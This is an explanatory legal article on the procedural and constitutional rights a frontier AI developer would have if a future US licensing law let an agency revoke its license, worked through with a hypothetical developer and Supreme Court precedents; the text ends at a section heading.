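# Due process, appeal and judicial review when an AI developer's license is revoked

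## What happens, legally, when an AI developer's license is revoked?

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. American governments license doctors, airlines, nuclear plants and dealers in explosives, and the agency that grants a license can usually suspend it temporarily or revoke it permanently. Because a revocation can end a business, US law gives the license holder procedural rights. The holder may learn what the agency accuses it of, answer the charge, and then seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Congress is now considering whether to license the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, usually called frontier models. If it does, much of this law will apply to them from the first day.

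### What the license would be

Lawmakers could require a license at several stages of a model's development. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) identifies three: assembling the computing cluster, training the model on it, and deploying the finished model to users. One license could cover the whole process, or each stage could require its own. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another before customers could use it. To keep a license, the holder would have to meet conditions, which might include protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, testing for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and monitoring for misuse afterwards.

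The effect of a revocation depends on which license the company loses. A company that loses its training license cannot build its next model, though its current ones may stay on sale. If it loses a deployment license, it can no longer offer a product that customers already use.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed in 1946, is the main federal law on agency procedure. It sets default rules for agency decisions and for court review of them. Its definition of "license", in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and any "other form of permission". A future AI law that used only the word "approval" or "authorization" would still create a license under the APA.

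As of December 2026, no federal or state law in the United States requires AI developers to be licensed. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). A developer that breaks these laws may face penalties, but it has no license for the state to revoke.

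At the federal level, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework in the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order bars reading the section on this framework as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In September, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, whose commitments are also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

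Critics say the system is less voluntary in practice than on paper. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, reports that ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and released it widely only after officials approved. The Center is an advocacy group and a sharp opponent of the administration, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic's model may have been legitimate. Its account still seems fair as far as it goes, and companies now have strong reasons to wait for government approval before releasing a model.

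A habit of asking first is different from a license required by statute, and an export license is a separate, much older requirement. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a federal list of more than 3,000 items that nobody may export, or export to certain countries, without a license. The rules define "export" so broadly that showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count, which helps explain how an export control could end public access at home. The paper also surveys every other power that the government might try to apply, and concludes that a full licensing regime for frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

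The proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that another bill would in effect require a permit to work on advanced AI at all. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would license the outside organizations that check developers, rather than the developers themselves, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

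### A revocation from first letter to ruling

Suppose Congress passes a licensing law and creates a federal agency to enforce it. Oxbow, an invented developer, holds a license to release its models. One condition is that Oxbow must test every new version for its ability to assist cyberattacks before customers get it. The agency comes to believe that Oxbow released a version without testing it. The law requires the agency to decide revocations "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Those words, from section 554 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, trigger formal adjudication, a trial-like hearing that is the most demanding procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Without them, Oxbow would get fewer procedural protections.

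Before the agency opens revocation proceedings, section 558(c) of the same title of the U.S. Code normally requires it to tell the license holder in writing which facts or conduct may warrant the action, and to give the holder a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". Oxbow can show that it ran the tests, or it can run them now and fix any problems they reveal. If the agency accepts either response, the matter may end there.

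The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) already has a procedure of this kind for explosives license holders. Under its *Opportunity for compliance* rule, ATF sends the holder a notice with its reasons, and the holder has 15 days from receipt to respond with facts, arguments or a proposal to fix the problem.

Section 558(c) lets an agency skip the warning letter and the chance to comply in cases of willfulness, or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". An AI agency that thinks a model is dangerous will want to use the safety exception. As worded, though, the exception removes only those two steps. It does not cancel a hearing that the licensing law requires, and it does not affect what the Constitution requires.

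If the letter does not resolve the dispute, the agency issues a formal notice of hearing. The notice must give the time and place, the legal authority for the hearing, and the matters of fact and law that the agency asserts. Oxbow may bring a lawyer. It may also offer to settle, and the agency must consider the offer when time, the nature of the proceeding and the public interest permit. Under a settlement, Oxbow might keep its license in return for outside monitoring.

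The hearing is much like a trial without a jury. The presiding officer is usually an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears the evidence and issues a first decision, though the heads of the agency may preside themselves. Because the agency is asking for the order, it carries the burden of proof under section 556 in the National Archives text. Oxbow can present documents and witnesses, rebut the agency's evidence, and cross-examine as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. The agency may base its decision only on the record of the hearing. If it relies on a material fact that is not in the evidence, Oxbow can ask for a chance to rebut it.

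Several rules keep the judge at a distance from the people who built the case. The agency's investigators and prosecutors may not supervise the judge or take part in the decision, except openly as witnesses or counsel. The judge may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and can join in. Interested outsiders may not lobby the decision-makers in private about the merits, and in this industry that would matter, since Oxbow's competitors would have plenty to gain from the result. (The separation between prosecuting and deciding does not bind the agency's own heads, who may do both.)

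Oxbow would have had less procedural protection when it first applied for its license than it has in a revocation. For initial licenses, the APA lets an agency take all or part of the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice the applicant. The agency can also skip the recommended decision if it finds on the record that urgency "imperatively and unavoidably" requires it. Neither shortcut is allowed in a revocation.

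After the hearing, both sides may propose findings and object to the judge's draft or first decision. Under 5 U.S.C. § 557, the final order must give findings, conclusions and reasons on every material issue in the record, so it could not simply state that Oxbow's model is unsafe.

The revocation of Oxbow's license takes effect on the date in the order, and filing a lawsuit does not by itself stop it. Oxbow needs a stay, an order that keeps a decision from taking effect while someone challenges it. Section 705 in the U.S. Code lets the agency postpone its own action if it finds that justice requires it. A reviewing court may also postpone the action "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury", and may attach conditions. For example, it might let Oxbow keep serving existing customers but not release anything new. Higher courts have the same power, so a company that is denied a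 stay in one court can ask the next court up.

The petition for review goes to the court named in the licensing law, or to any court with jurisdiction if the law names none. In general a court will review only final agency action, so Oxbow could not ordinarily have sued over the first letter or over a ruling on evidence halfway through the hearing. It raises those complaints in this petition, along with its others. Oxbow does not have to ask the agency to reconsider first unless a statute expressly requires it. The agency may adopt a rule requiring an appeal to a higher official before court review, but only if it also makes the revocation inoperative during that appeal, so an agency that wants revocations to take effect quickly has good reason not to adopt one.

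The court can generally uphold the revocation, set it aside, or send the case back to the agency for better reasons or a missing step, which is called a remand. Section 706 lists the grounds for setting a revocation aside, including that the decision was arbitrary, violated the Constitution, exceeded the agency's powers, skipped a required procedure, or lacked substantial evidence in the hearing record. Oxbow does not win automatically by showing an error, because the court must consider whether the error did any harm. If Oxbow wins only because the agency botched the hearing, the agency can usually hold a proper one and revoke the license again.

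### Where the rights come from

Almost all of Oxbow's rights described so far come from the APA, a statute that Congress can change. The Constitution and the licensing law itself are equally important sources of rights.

Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government may not deprive any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The Fourteenth Amendment puts the same restriction on the states. Procedural due process, the part of this rule that concerns notice and hearings, requires government to use fair procedures before, or soon after, it takes any of these. Justia's *Due Process*, an annotated text of the Fifth Amendment, treats the two clauses as meaning substantially the same where fair hearings are concerned. A state AI agency would therefore face much the same constitutional test as a federal one. The APA governs only federal agencies, so a state agency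 would instead follow its own state's law on agency procedure.

A company can claim these protections. The Supreme Court accepted in the *Sinking Fund Cases* of 1879 that corporations are among the "persons" whom the Fifth Amendment covers. Justia's *Due Process of Law* recounts an old dispute over whether the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment had companies in mind, but it has little practical effect today. The APA also defines "person" to include a corporation. To receive constitutional due process, however, a developer must first establish that its license counts as property or liberty.

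The licensing law is the most flexible of the three. Congress could give developers more protection than the APA does, such as sixty days to cure a violation or a guaranteed hearing before a panel of technical experts, and 5 U.S.C. § 559 preserves such additional requirements. Congress could also give them less, but it would have to do so explicitly, because under section 559 a later statute displaces the APA only "to the extent that it does so expressly".

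Congress cannot give license holders less process than the Constitution requires. In *Murray's Lessee v. Hoboken Land & Improvement Co.* (1856), the Supreme Court held that Congress is not free to make any process "due process of law" simply "by its mere will". The 1946 text of the APA included a line to the same effect, but Congress dropped it as surplusage when it recodified the act in 1966, because no statute can override the Constitution anyway. So if an AI licensing law clearly allowed the agency to revoke a license by email, with no chance to respond at any point, Oxbow would have no complaint under the APA, but it could still argue in court that the law was unconstitutional.

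### Fairness and time

Procedure takes time, and with an AI model the delay may be the main drawback. If the agency is wrong about Oxbow, and the tests took place but someone misfiled the results, then the letter, the hearing and the cross-examination protect a law-abiding company from ruin, and its customers keep a product that was never dangerous. If the agency is right, and the model does help people break into hospital networks, the model stays in use through the fifteen days, the hearing, the objections and perhaps the stay, unless something else stops it in the meantime. The agency cannot be certain at the outset which case it has, and it holds the hearing to find out.

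People who favor regulating frontier AI see reasons for both speed and court review. Smith suggested that speed may be the most important attribute of a licensing body, given how fast the technology moves. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but wants that power to come with disclosure and access to the courts. It fears that a White House could block one company's model and allow a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family has invested. Without access to the courts, the blocked company would have no remedy.

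## Does a developer have a constitutionally protected interest in its license?

The first question in any constitutional challenge is whether Oxbow has a protected interest, meaning a liberty or property interest whose loss triggers the right to due process. If its license is neither property nor liberty, the Constitution doesn't require notice, reasons or a hearing, however much money the company loses. Oxbow would then have only the rights Congress gave it by statute.

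### Entitlements

The modern test for a property interest comes from a dispute over a teaching job. Wisconsin State University–Oshkosh hired David Roth as an assistant professor of political science from September 1, 1968, to June 30, 1969. The university then told him that it would not rehire him, and gave no reason. Two lower courts sided with Roth. The trial court weighed his interest in keeping the job against the university's interest in letting him go without formal procedures, and decided that his interest was greater.

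In *Board of Regents of State Colleges v. Roth* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed those rulings by five votes to three. The majority held that whether a person is due any hearing depends on the kind of interest they stand to lose, not its weight. Once a hearing is due, weighing the interests helps a court decide what kind. A frontier developer may have spent billions of dollars on a model, but that fact alone affects only the weight of its interest.

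Under *Roth*, an interest counts as property if the holder has "a legitimate claim of entitlement" to it. Needing it or hoping to keep it is not enough. The entitlement must come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute, a contract or an established understanding. Roth's appointment secured his job only until June 30. If the university had dismissed him in March, he would have had a property interest in the rest of the year.

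In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that "mutually explicit understandings" can create an entitlement that no contract spells out. Robert Sindermann had taught in the Texas state college system for ten years, the last four at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. The college had no tenure system, but its faculty guide told teachers that the administration wanted each of them to "feel that he has permanent tenure" as long as his work was satisfactory and his attitude cooperative. Sindermann's private belief that he would keep his job was not enough. He had to prove that the college's own rules and practices supported that belief, and if he did, he would be entitled to a hearing but not guaranteed his job back.

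Sindermann also alleged that the college had dropped him for publicly criticizing its regents. The Supreme Court sided with him on this point too, holding that government may not withhold a benefit to punish protected speech, even when the person has no right to the benefit. So if an AI agency refused to renew Oxbow's license because the company's chief executive had attacked the president's AI policy, Oxbow could sue under the First Amendment without showing that the license was property.

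### Holders and applicants

A year before *Roth*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied due process to a license in *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. A five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000 in damages. Bell had no insurance, so Georgia law required him to post security for that sum or lose his driver's license. At the state's hearing, the official refused to consider his evidence that the accident was not his fault.

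In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), all nine justices agreed that Georgia had to change its procedure for suspending driver's licenses. Justice Brennan wrote for six of them that once a state has issued a license, keeping it may become "essential in the pursuit of a livelihood", and the state may not take it away without due process. It made no difference whether Georgia called the license a right or a privilege. In *Dixon v. Love* (1977), the Supreme Court treated it as clear that due process applies to the loss of a driver's license. A license to sell a company's main product seems at least as important to its holder.

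Brennan added that Georgia could have refused licenses to all uninsured drivers from the start. The government has much more freedom to refuse a license than to revoke one, so an applicant is usually in a weaker position than a holder, who has already hired staff, signed customers and raised money in reliance on official permission.

Applicants sometimes have due process protection. A footnote in *Roth* discusses *Goldsmith v. Board of Tax Appeals* (1926), in which a federal tax board had refused to let a lawyer practice before it. The board had published rules on who was eligible, and Chief Justice Taft wrote that those rules gave the applicant a claim to which due process applied, though the Court decided the case on other grounds. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), however, the Court said it had never held that applicants for benefits, as distinct from people already receiving them, have a protected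 entitlement.

Whether an AI developer has a protected interest in its license would probably depend on the wording of the licensing law. An applicant would have a basis for claiming a license if the law said "The agency shall license any model that passes the following tests," but very little basis if it said "The agency may license a model if it finds that release would serve the public interest." A list of disqualifications is also weak support for a claim. In *Scott v. Village of Kewaskum* (1986), a liquor license case, a federal appeals court noted that Wisconsin law barred felons and minors from holding a license but did not specify when a village had to grant one.

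### How discretion defeats an entitlement

If officials may grant or withhold a benefit as they see fit, nobody is entitled to it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Gonzales* (2005). Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. When he took their three daughters, she repeatedly asked the police to enforce the order, but they did nothing, and he murdered the girls. A Colorado statute provided that officers "shall arrest" a person who violates such an order, or seek a warrant if an arrest is impractical. Seven justices nonetheless held that Gonzales had no property interest in enforcement, because police have traditionally had discretion over arrests and the statute did not clearly remove it.

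Three other parts of the opinion bear on AI licenses. In the first, the Court held that an entitlement to "nothing but procedure" cannot be the basis of a property interest. A law might, for example, require the agency to hold a hearing before revoking a license but then let it revoke for any reason. Oxbow would have a statutory right to the hearing, but it would have no property for the Constitution to protect, and Congress could abolish the hearing later.

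The Court also doubted that a right to police enforcement could be property, even if Colorado had created one, partly because it had no ascertainable monetary value. A developer would not face this problem, because an AI license could be among the most valuable permits a government has ever issued.

Finally, the majority relied on *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), which distinguishes action against a person's own legal rights from action against someone else that only incidentally harms that person. Thousands of businesses might build products on Oxbow's model, and some might fail when it is withdrawn. Under *O'Bannon*, these businesses would probably have no constitutional right to be heard, because the agency acted against Oxbow.

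### Three clauses

A **"revocable only for cause"** clause creates the strongest property interest of the three. It would let the agency revoke Oxbow's license only on listed grounds, such as skipping a required test or failing to protect the model's weights. In *Club Misty v. Laski* (2000), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, compared a liquor license that officials may revoke during its term only for cause to a tenured teacher's contract. Oxbow could likewise keep its license unless cause exists, and the hearing would be its chance to show that none does.

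Congress might define cause very loosely, for example by allowing revocation whenever the agency "determines that continued operation poses an unacceptable risk". Some looseness is sensible because nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance, but a ground that covers almost anything barely limits the agency. Courts would have to ask whether the standard really restrains the agency, and Oxbow would have a much better claim if the statute listed the factors behind "unacceptable risk" than if it used the phrase alone.

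The clause **"revocable at the agency's discretion"** probably creates no property interest, even while the license is in force. Oxbow could cite *Bell*, which has broad language about issued licenses. The agency would answer that Georgia could suspend a driver's license only under conditions set by statute, and that *Roth*, which came later, requires an entitlement. The agency's argument is stronger. Oxbow could also argue that the APA forbids arbitrary revocations. But if that general ban created an entitlement, almost every federal benefit would be property, and the rule that discretionary benefits are not property would have little effect.

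Oxbow's best argument would rest on the agency's own conduct. If the agency published guidelines promising to revoke licenses only for listed violations, and followed them for years, Oxbow could argue under *Sindermann* that these "rules or understandings" had limited the agency's discretion. An agency that wanted to avoid this result would keep repeating that its guidelines are not binding. That would protect its legal position but make it harder for developers to plan.

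If the license "expires after 12 months," Oxbow has a property interest that ends when those 12 months do. Roth's appointment similarly gave him security until its last day and none afterwards. If the law provides for expiry but not for revocation at will before then, a court would probably treat the license as secure for its full term.

Liquor cases show that a protected interest in a license can end when the license expires. In 2006, the First Circuit rejected a claim by the Varses, a Rhode Island family with a security interest in a liquor license, that officials had ended it without due process. The family lost because the license had expired by its own terms, and their protected interest had ended with it. In *Las Fuentes, Inc. v. City of Chicago* (1991), the Illinois Appellate Court likewise required due process for revoking a license but not for declining to renew one.

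The government has less freedom to let a license expire than these cases suggest if the law also promises renewal. A provision that the agency "shall renew unless the holder has violated this Act" would create an entitlement that lasts beyond the twelve months. A long habit of routine renewal might do so too, though Roth failed with a version of this argument. He said the university rehired most teachers on one-year appointments, but the trial court had found no practice strong enough to amount to a "common law" of reemployment. The APA can also keep an expiring license in effect while the agency considers a timely renewal application.

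### Can Congress declare that a license is not property?

Congress might try to avoid creating a protected interest by stating in the licensing law that a license is not property. Section 301 of the Communications Act is a partial precedent. In FindLaw's text, it provides for the use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof", and adds that no license shall create "any right, beyond the terms, conditions, and periods of the license". Broadcast licenses last up to eight years, and the Federal Communications Commission may renew them if it finds that renewal would serve the public interest.

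This wording stops a broadcaster from claiming to own a frequency, or to hold it after the license ends. It denies only rights *beyond* the license's terms, which leaves room for rights within them. The act requires a hearing before revocation, so a broadcaster seldom needs the Constitution to get one. Broadcasting is also an imperfect analogy for AI. Radio channels are a scarce resource under federal control, and the license lets a private company use one for a limited time. An AI developer builds its model with its own money, usually on chips it owns or rents, and the license only permits it to use what it has made.

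Illinois went further by declaring in its liquor law that a license "shall be purely a personal privilege" and "shall not constitute property". In *Reed v. Village of Shorewood* (1983), the Seventh Circuit held that the license was property despite this language, because officials could revoke it during its term only for cause. On this view, property is what is "securely and durably yours" under the law, whatever the legislature calls it. In *Las Fuentes*, the Illinois Appellate Court agreed with the statute that a liquor license is not property but still required due process for a revocation, so the holder gets a hearing under either decision.

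*Castle Rock* supports the approach in *Reed*. The Supreme Court explained that the statute determines what the holder has, but federal constitutional law determines whether that amounts to an entitlement. A label alone in an AI statute would therefore probably not defeat a developer's property interest if the rest of the law made the license secure. The label might still decide a close case, for example where the grounds for revocation were vague.

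Congress could not instead grant a secure license and fix a very weak procedure for taking it away, an idea the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill was a security guard whose school board fired him for failing to disclose a conviction for grand larceny. He had thought the offense was a misdemeanor, and nobody gave him a chance to explain before he lost his job. Under Ohio law, civil servants like him kept their posts during good behavior, and the same statute set out the procedure for removing them. His employer's side argued that an employee who accepted the job security also had to accept the limited procedure, or, in a phrase from an earlier opinion, take "the bitter with the sweet".

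That earlier opinion had won only three votes, and the majority in *Loudermill* rejected its theory, reasoning that if a legislature could define property by the procedure for removing it, the Due Process Clause would guarantee nothing. A legislature may decline to create a property interest, but once it creates one, the Constitution determines the minimum procedure for taking it away.

Congress therefore must choose between making a license secure enough for developers and their investors to rely on and letting the agency revoke it without constitutional due process. Making the license secure requires limiting the grounds for revocation, and those limits entitle the developer to due process. If the license were revocable only for cause, Oxbow's challenge to a law allowing revocation by email would probably succeed.

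### Mark and Scher's proposal

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies several of these cases to AI. Alex Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They favor requiring government approval before a developer trains or releases a dangerous model, and they want such a law to survive in court. The institute's page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), says that the subject is outside Scher's team's expertise and that the analysis is a starting point.

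They first consider when an entitlement to a model begins. They think courts are unlikely to find one before the model exists, but that money already spent on algorithms and design might create an expectation of one. They therefore want the law to specify the stage at which the entitlement begins, and they suggest that certification start as early as the idea for a model.

The advice to be specific is sound. The worry about money already spent is weaker, because under *Roth* a one-sided expectation is not enough, and spending money does not turn it into an entitlement. Early certification reduces what a company has at stake if the agency refuses, but it also has a drawback for the government. Each certificate may itself be property, so the developer could acquire protected interests sooner than it would under a single license at release.

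Mark and Scher use *Roth* to argue for licenses that lapse unless renewed, since an indefinite license would create an indefinite entitlement. This is their most useful suggestion, and the liquor cases support it, but it would not help in the situation that worries them most. If a model turns out to be dangerous in the third month of a twelve-month license, the developer still has a property interest in the license for the remaining nine months. Only a very short term would avoid this, and a company that had to reapply every few weeks could hardly sign a long contract. Lapsing licenses also make it easier for officials to refuse renewal without explanation, a particular worry in an industry with few firms and close political ties. Justice Douglas objected similarly in his *Roth* dissent that without a statement of reasons and a chance to rebut them, a person who suspects retaliation can do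 little except sue.

They read *Bell* to mean that a court may require a hearing on a developer's "level of fault" before its license ends, and they find it unclear how the case would apply to matters other than liability. But *Bell* fairly clearly requires the hearing to cover every "element essential to the decision". Georgia had to consider fault because fault mattered under its own law. For instance, a driver kept his license if a court had cleared him. The Supreme Court assumed that a narrower hearing would have been enough under a true no-fault scheme. So if an AI law allows revocation whenever a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the hearing must cover whether this model can, and Oxbow's good intentions would be irrelevant. If the law requires willful neglect, the hearing must cover willfulness too.

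Mark and Scher also accept that in a real emergency the government could act before a full hearing, as *Bell* allows. They argue from the Fourteenth Amendment rather than the Fifth, which makes little difference here. Their executive summary calls due process concerns about approval rules "negligible". That is hard to reconcile with the body of the paper, which concludes, more in line with the case law, that a developer may be owed a hearing before it loses its license.

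### Trade secrets and model weights

A developer with no property interest in its license still owns other property. Mark and Scher mention copyright in code and trade secrets in model weights. The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), which arose from pesticide licensing. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its health and safety data to register its products. It objected when the law let the agency use that data in considering competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets recognized by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment.

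The weights of a closed model fit this description well. They are valuable because competitors do not have them, and developers work hard to keep them secret. A developer that publishes its weights no longer has a secret to protect, though it may have other rights.

Revocation alone, however, does not take the weights. Oxbow would still have them on its servers, and they would remain secret. It would have lost permission to use them in a certain way. If that counted as a loss of property, every discretionary license would in effect be protected. The trade-secret argument becomes much stronger if the order also requires Oxbow to delete the weights, hand them to the agency or disclose how it trained them. Oxbow could then demand due process for the weights themselves.

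*Monsanto* also concerned compensation, which is a separate question from whether the owner gets a hearing. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Monsanto had a good claim for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute guaranteed confidentiality. It had none for later data, because by then companies had notice of how the EPA might use what they submitted. An AI licensing law could likewise set out in advance what the agency may do with the weights and test results it receives. Mark and Scher leave takings aside but note that investment in a restricted model might raise the issue.

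### Reputation and the right to work

A developer can also claim a liberty interest, which is most useful when the license itself gives it little protection. A Wisconsin law once let officials forbid the sale of alcohol to people they considered excessive drinkers. A police chief posted a notice in local liquor stores forbidding sales to Norma Constantineau, without warning her or hearing her side. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court held that she had a right to notice and a hearing because her good name was at stake.

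The Court narrowed this protection in *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Police in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. Davis lost because damage to reputation alone is not a loss of liberty or property. The majority explained that Constantineau had also lost her legal right to buy alcohol. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call "stigma-plus," a claimant must show both a damaging public accusation by the government and the loss of a legal right or status. Courts applied this rule in 2026 to government action against Anthropic.

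Suppose the agency revokes a purely discretionary license and announces that Oxbow faked its safety tests. Oxbow has no property interest, but it has a good stigma-plus claim, because the agency has accused it of dishonesty, the sort of charge *Roth* gives as an example, and has taken away a legal permission it held. The claim would be weaker if the agency had announced that the model failed a cyberattack test, because a technical shortcoming reflects less on the company's honesty. It would be weaker still if the license had simply expired, since the government would have taken away nothing that Oxbow still held.

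The remedy is also limited. According to a footnote in *Roth*, the hearing is meant to let the person clear his name, after which the employer may still turn him away for other reasons. Oxbow might prove that its tests were honest and still lose its license. A cautious agency could avoid the claim by revoking the license without a public explanation, but then the people who use Oxbow's model would never learn what was wrong with it.

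Under *Roth*, which quotes an older case, liberty also includes the freedom "to engage in any of the common occupations of life". Losing one job does not violate that freedom. The Court treats exclusion from a whole profession differently, and has required a full hearing before a lawyer is refused admission to the bar. A developer that lost its permission to build advanced models anywhere in the United States could argue that the agency had closed its occupation to it. It is uncertain whether training frontier models is a "common" occupation, and these cases involved individuals rather than companies. An engineer whom the agency barred from the field would have a stronger argument than Oxbow.

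## How much procedure is due, and must it come before the revocation?

If Oxbow's license is property, the Constitution entitles the company to some kind of hearing. The hearing could be anything from a trial with witnesses to a week to answer a letter, and it could come before or after the revocation takes effect. Timing is usually the harder dispute, because if the hearing comes first, the model stays in use until it ends.

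### Goldberg and Mathews

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the most demanding answer in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City was ending some residents' welfare payments after an informal review and offering a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a mistake could otherwise deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It also quoted the trial court's view that cutting off someone in "brutal need" without a prior hearing was unconscionable unless "overwhelming considerations" justified it. The city had to give timely notice with reasons and let the recipient bring a lawyer, confront adverse witnesses and argue in person. An impartial official then had to decide on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result.

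Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons, and invited him to send more information. He replied in writing, but his benefits stopped anyway, and the wait for a live hearing was over a year. He sued, arguing that the hearing should come before benefits stopped, and the Court ruled against him six to two.

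Justice Powell's majority opinion said that courts should generally weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedures will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Lawyers call this Mathews balancing, and federal courts applied it to an AI company's case in 2026. In Eldridge's case, all three factors favored the government. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and he would receive full back pay if he won later. The decision to stop his benefits depended on medical evidence, which doctors can present well in writing, so a live hearing would add little accuracy. Offering everyone a hearing before payments stopped would also be expensive, because most people would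 request one if they kept being paid until it ended. Powell added that cost alone is not "a controlling weight".

Before the agency stopped Eldridge's payments, it let his representative read the file and let him answer its reasons in writing. The Court's "ordinary principle" is that "something less than an evidentiary hearing" is enough before an agency acts. For Oxbow, this suggests a paper hearing before the revocation and a fuller hearing after it.

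Justice Brennan noted in dissent that while Eldridge waited, he lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and the whole family slept in one bed. The majority had considered disabled workers in general because it said procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That approach is sensible for a program that paid about 3.7 million people. But there may be only a handful of licensed frontier developers, so a court would probably examine the individual developer's circumstances much more closely.

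Two of the government's strongest points against Eldridge are weaker against Oxbow. Holding a few hearings a year would cost an agency very little. And while Eldridge could collect back benefits if he won, Oxbow could not use the APA to recover its lost revenue. The APA allows suits for relief "other than money damages", so a court could only restore the license. But a large loss is not the same as brutal need, since a developer with billions in the bank can wait for a ruling. A start-up with one model might not survive the wait.

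### Drivers and a horse trainer

The Court applied the *Mathews* test to a driver's license in *Dixon v. Love* (1977). Illinois revoked the license of anyone who had earned three suspensions within ten years. Love, a Chicago truck driver, reached that total with his third speeding conviction in a year. The state notified him that the revocation would take effect within days and offered a hearing only afterwards. The Court upheld this procedure because the rule was almost automatic, which left little room for error, and a driver could correct a clerical mistake by writing in. Love had also been able to contest each conviction in court. He did not dispute them, and wanted a hearing only to ask for leniency. The Court thought that such a hearing might make a driver "feel that he has received more personal attention" but would protect no substantive right.

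The Court also gave heavy weight to safety in *Dixon*, where Illinois wanted dangerous drivers off the road quickly. It had required a prior hearing in *Bell v. Burson*, but Georgia's law in that case existed only to secure money for accident victims.

In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), the driver did dispute some of the facts. After a collision in Massachusetts, police arrested Donald Montrym for drunk driving, and he refused a breath test. About twenty minutes later, after talking to a lawyer, he asked to take it, and the police said no. A judge dismissed the drunk-driving charge, but state law required a 90-day suspension for refusing the test. Montrym said that nobody had warned him of this penalty, but the officer wrote in the report that he had been warned.

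The Court upheld the suspension by five votes to four. Chief Justice Burger wrote that when a prompt hearing follows, the procedure before a suspension generally needs to provide only "a reasonably reliable basis" for believing the facts. A sworn report from a trained officer was enough, especially since Montrym could have had a hearing on the day he gave up his license. Burger also said that states have "great leeway" to use summary procedures for public health and safety, and that a prior hearing would have given drivers a reason to refuse the test and demand a hearing to delay suspension. Justice Stewart, dissenting, replied that the state was punishing a failure to cooperate, which was no emergency, and that it had taken the officer's word over the driver's.

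An AI law could easily contain a similar rule, under which a developer loses its license at once if it refuses to let government evaluators test its model. *Mackey* gives that rule good support, because a refusal is fairly simple to establish and a slow prior hearing would reward the developer for refusing. But the agency would have to offer a hearing almost as quickly as Massachusetts did.

The closest match for a dispute over a dangerous model is *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). John Barchi trained harness-racing horses in New York, and one of them tested positive for a drug after a race in June 1976. Under state rules, a positive test created a presumption that the trainer had drugged the horse or failed to guard it. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim that he knew nothing about the drugging. The state suspended him for 15 days.

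Five justices held that New York could suspend Barchi before a formal hearing. At that stage the state needed only probable cause, and an expert's statement was enough to establish it, "although untested and not beyond error". It helped the state that sixteen days passed between the notice and the suspension, and that Barchi gave investigators his side of the story in that time.

New York still lost because its law set no deadline for the hearing after a suspension, and then gave the racing board up to 30 days to decide. A trainer could easily serve all 15 days of a suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court held that the hearing must begin and end "without appreciable delay". All nine justices agreed that the state had failed on this point, but four of them, in Justice Brennan's separate opinion, would not have decided whether Barchi was also entitled to a hearing before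 the suspension.

### When the hearing can come afterwards

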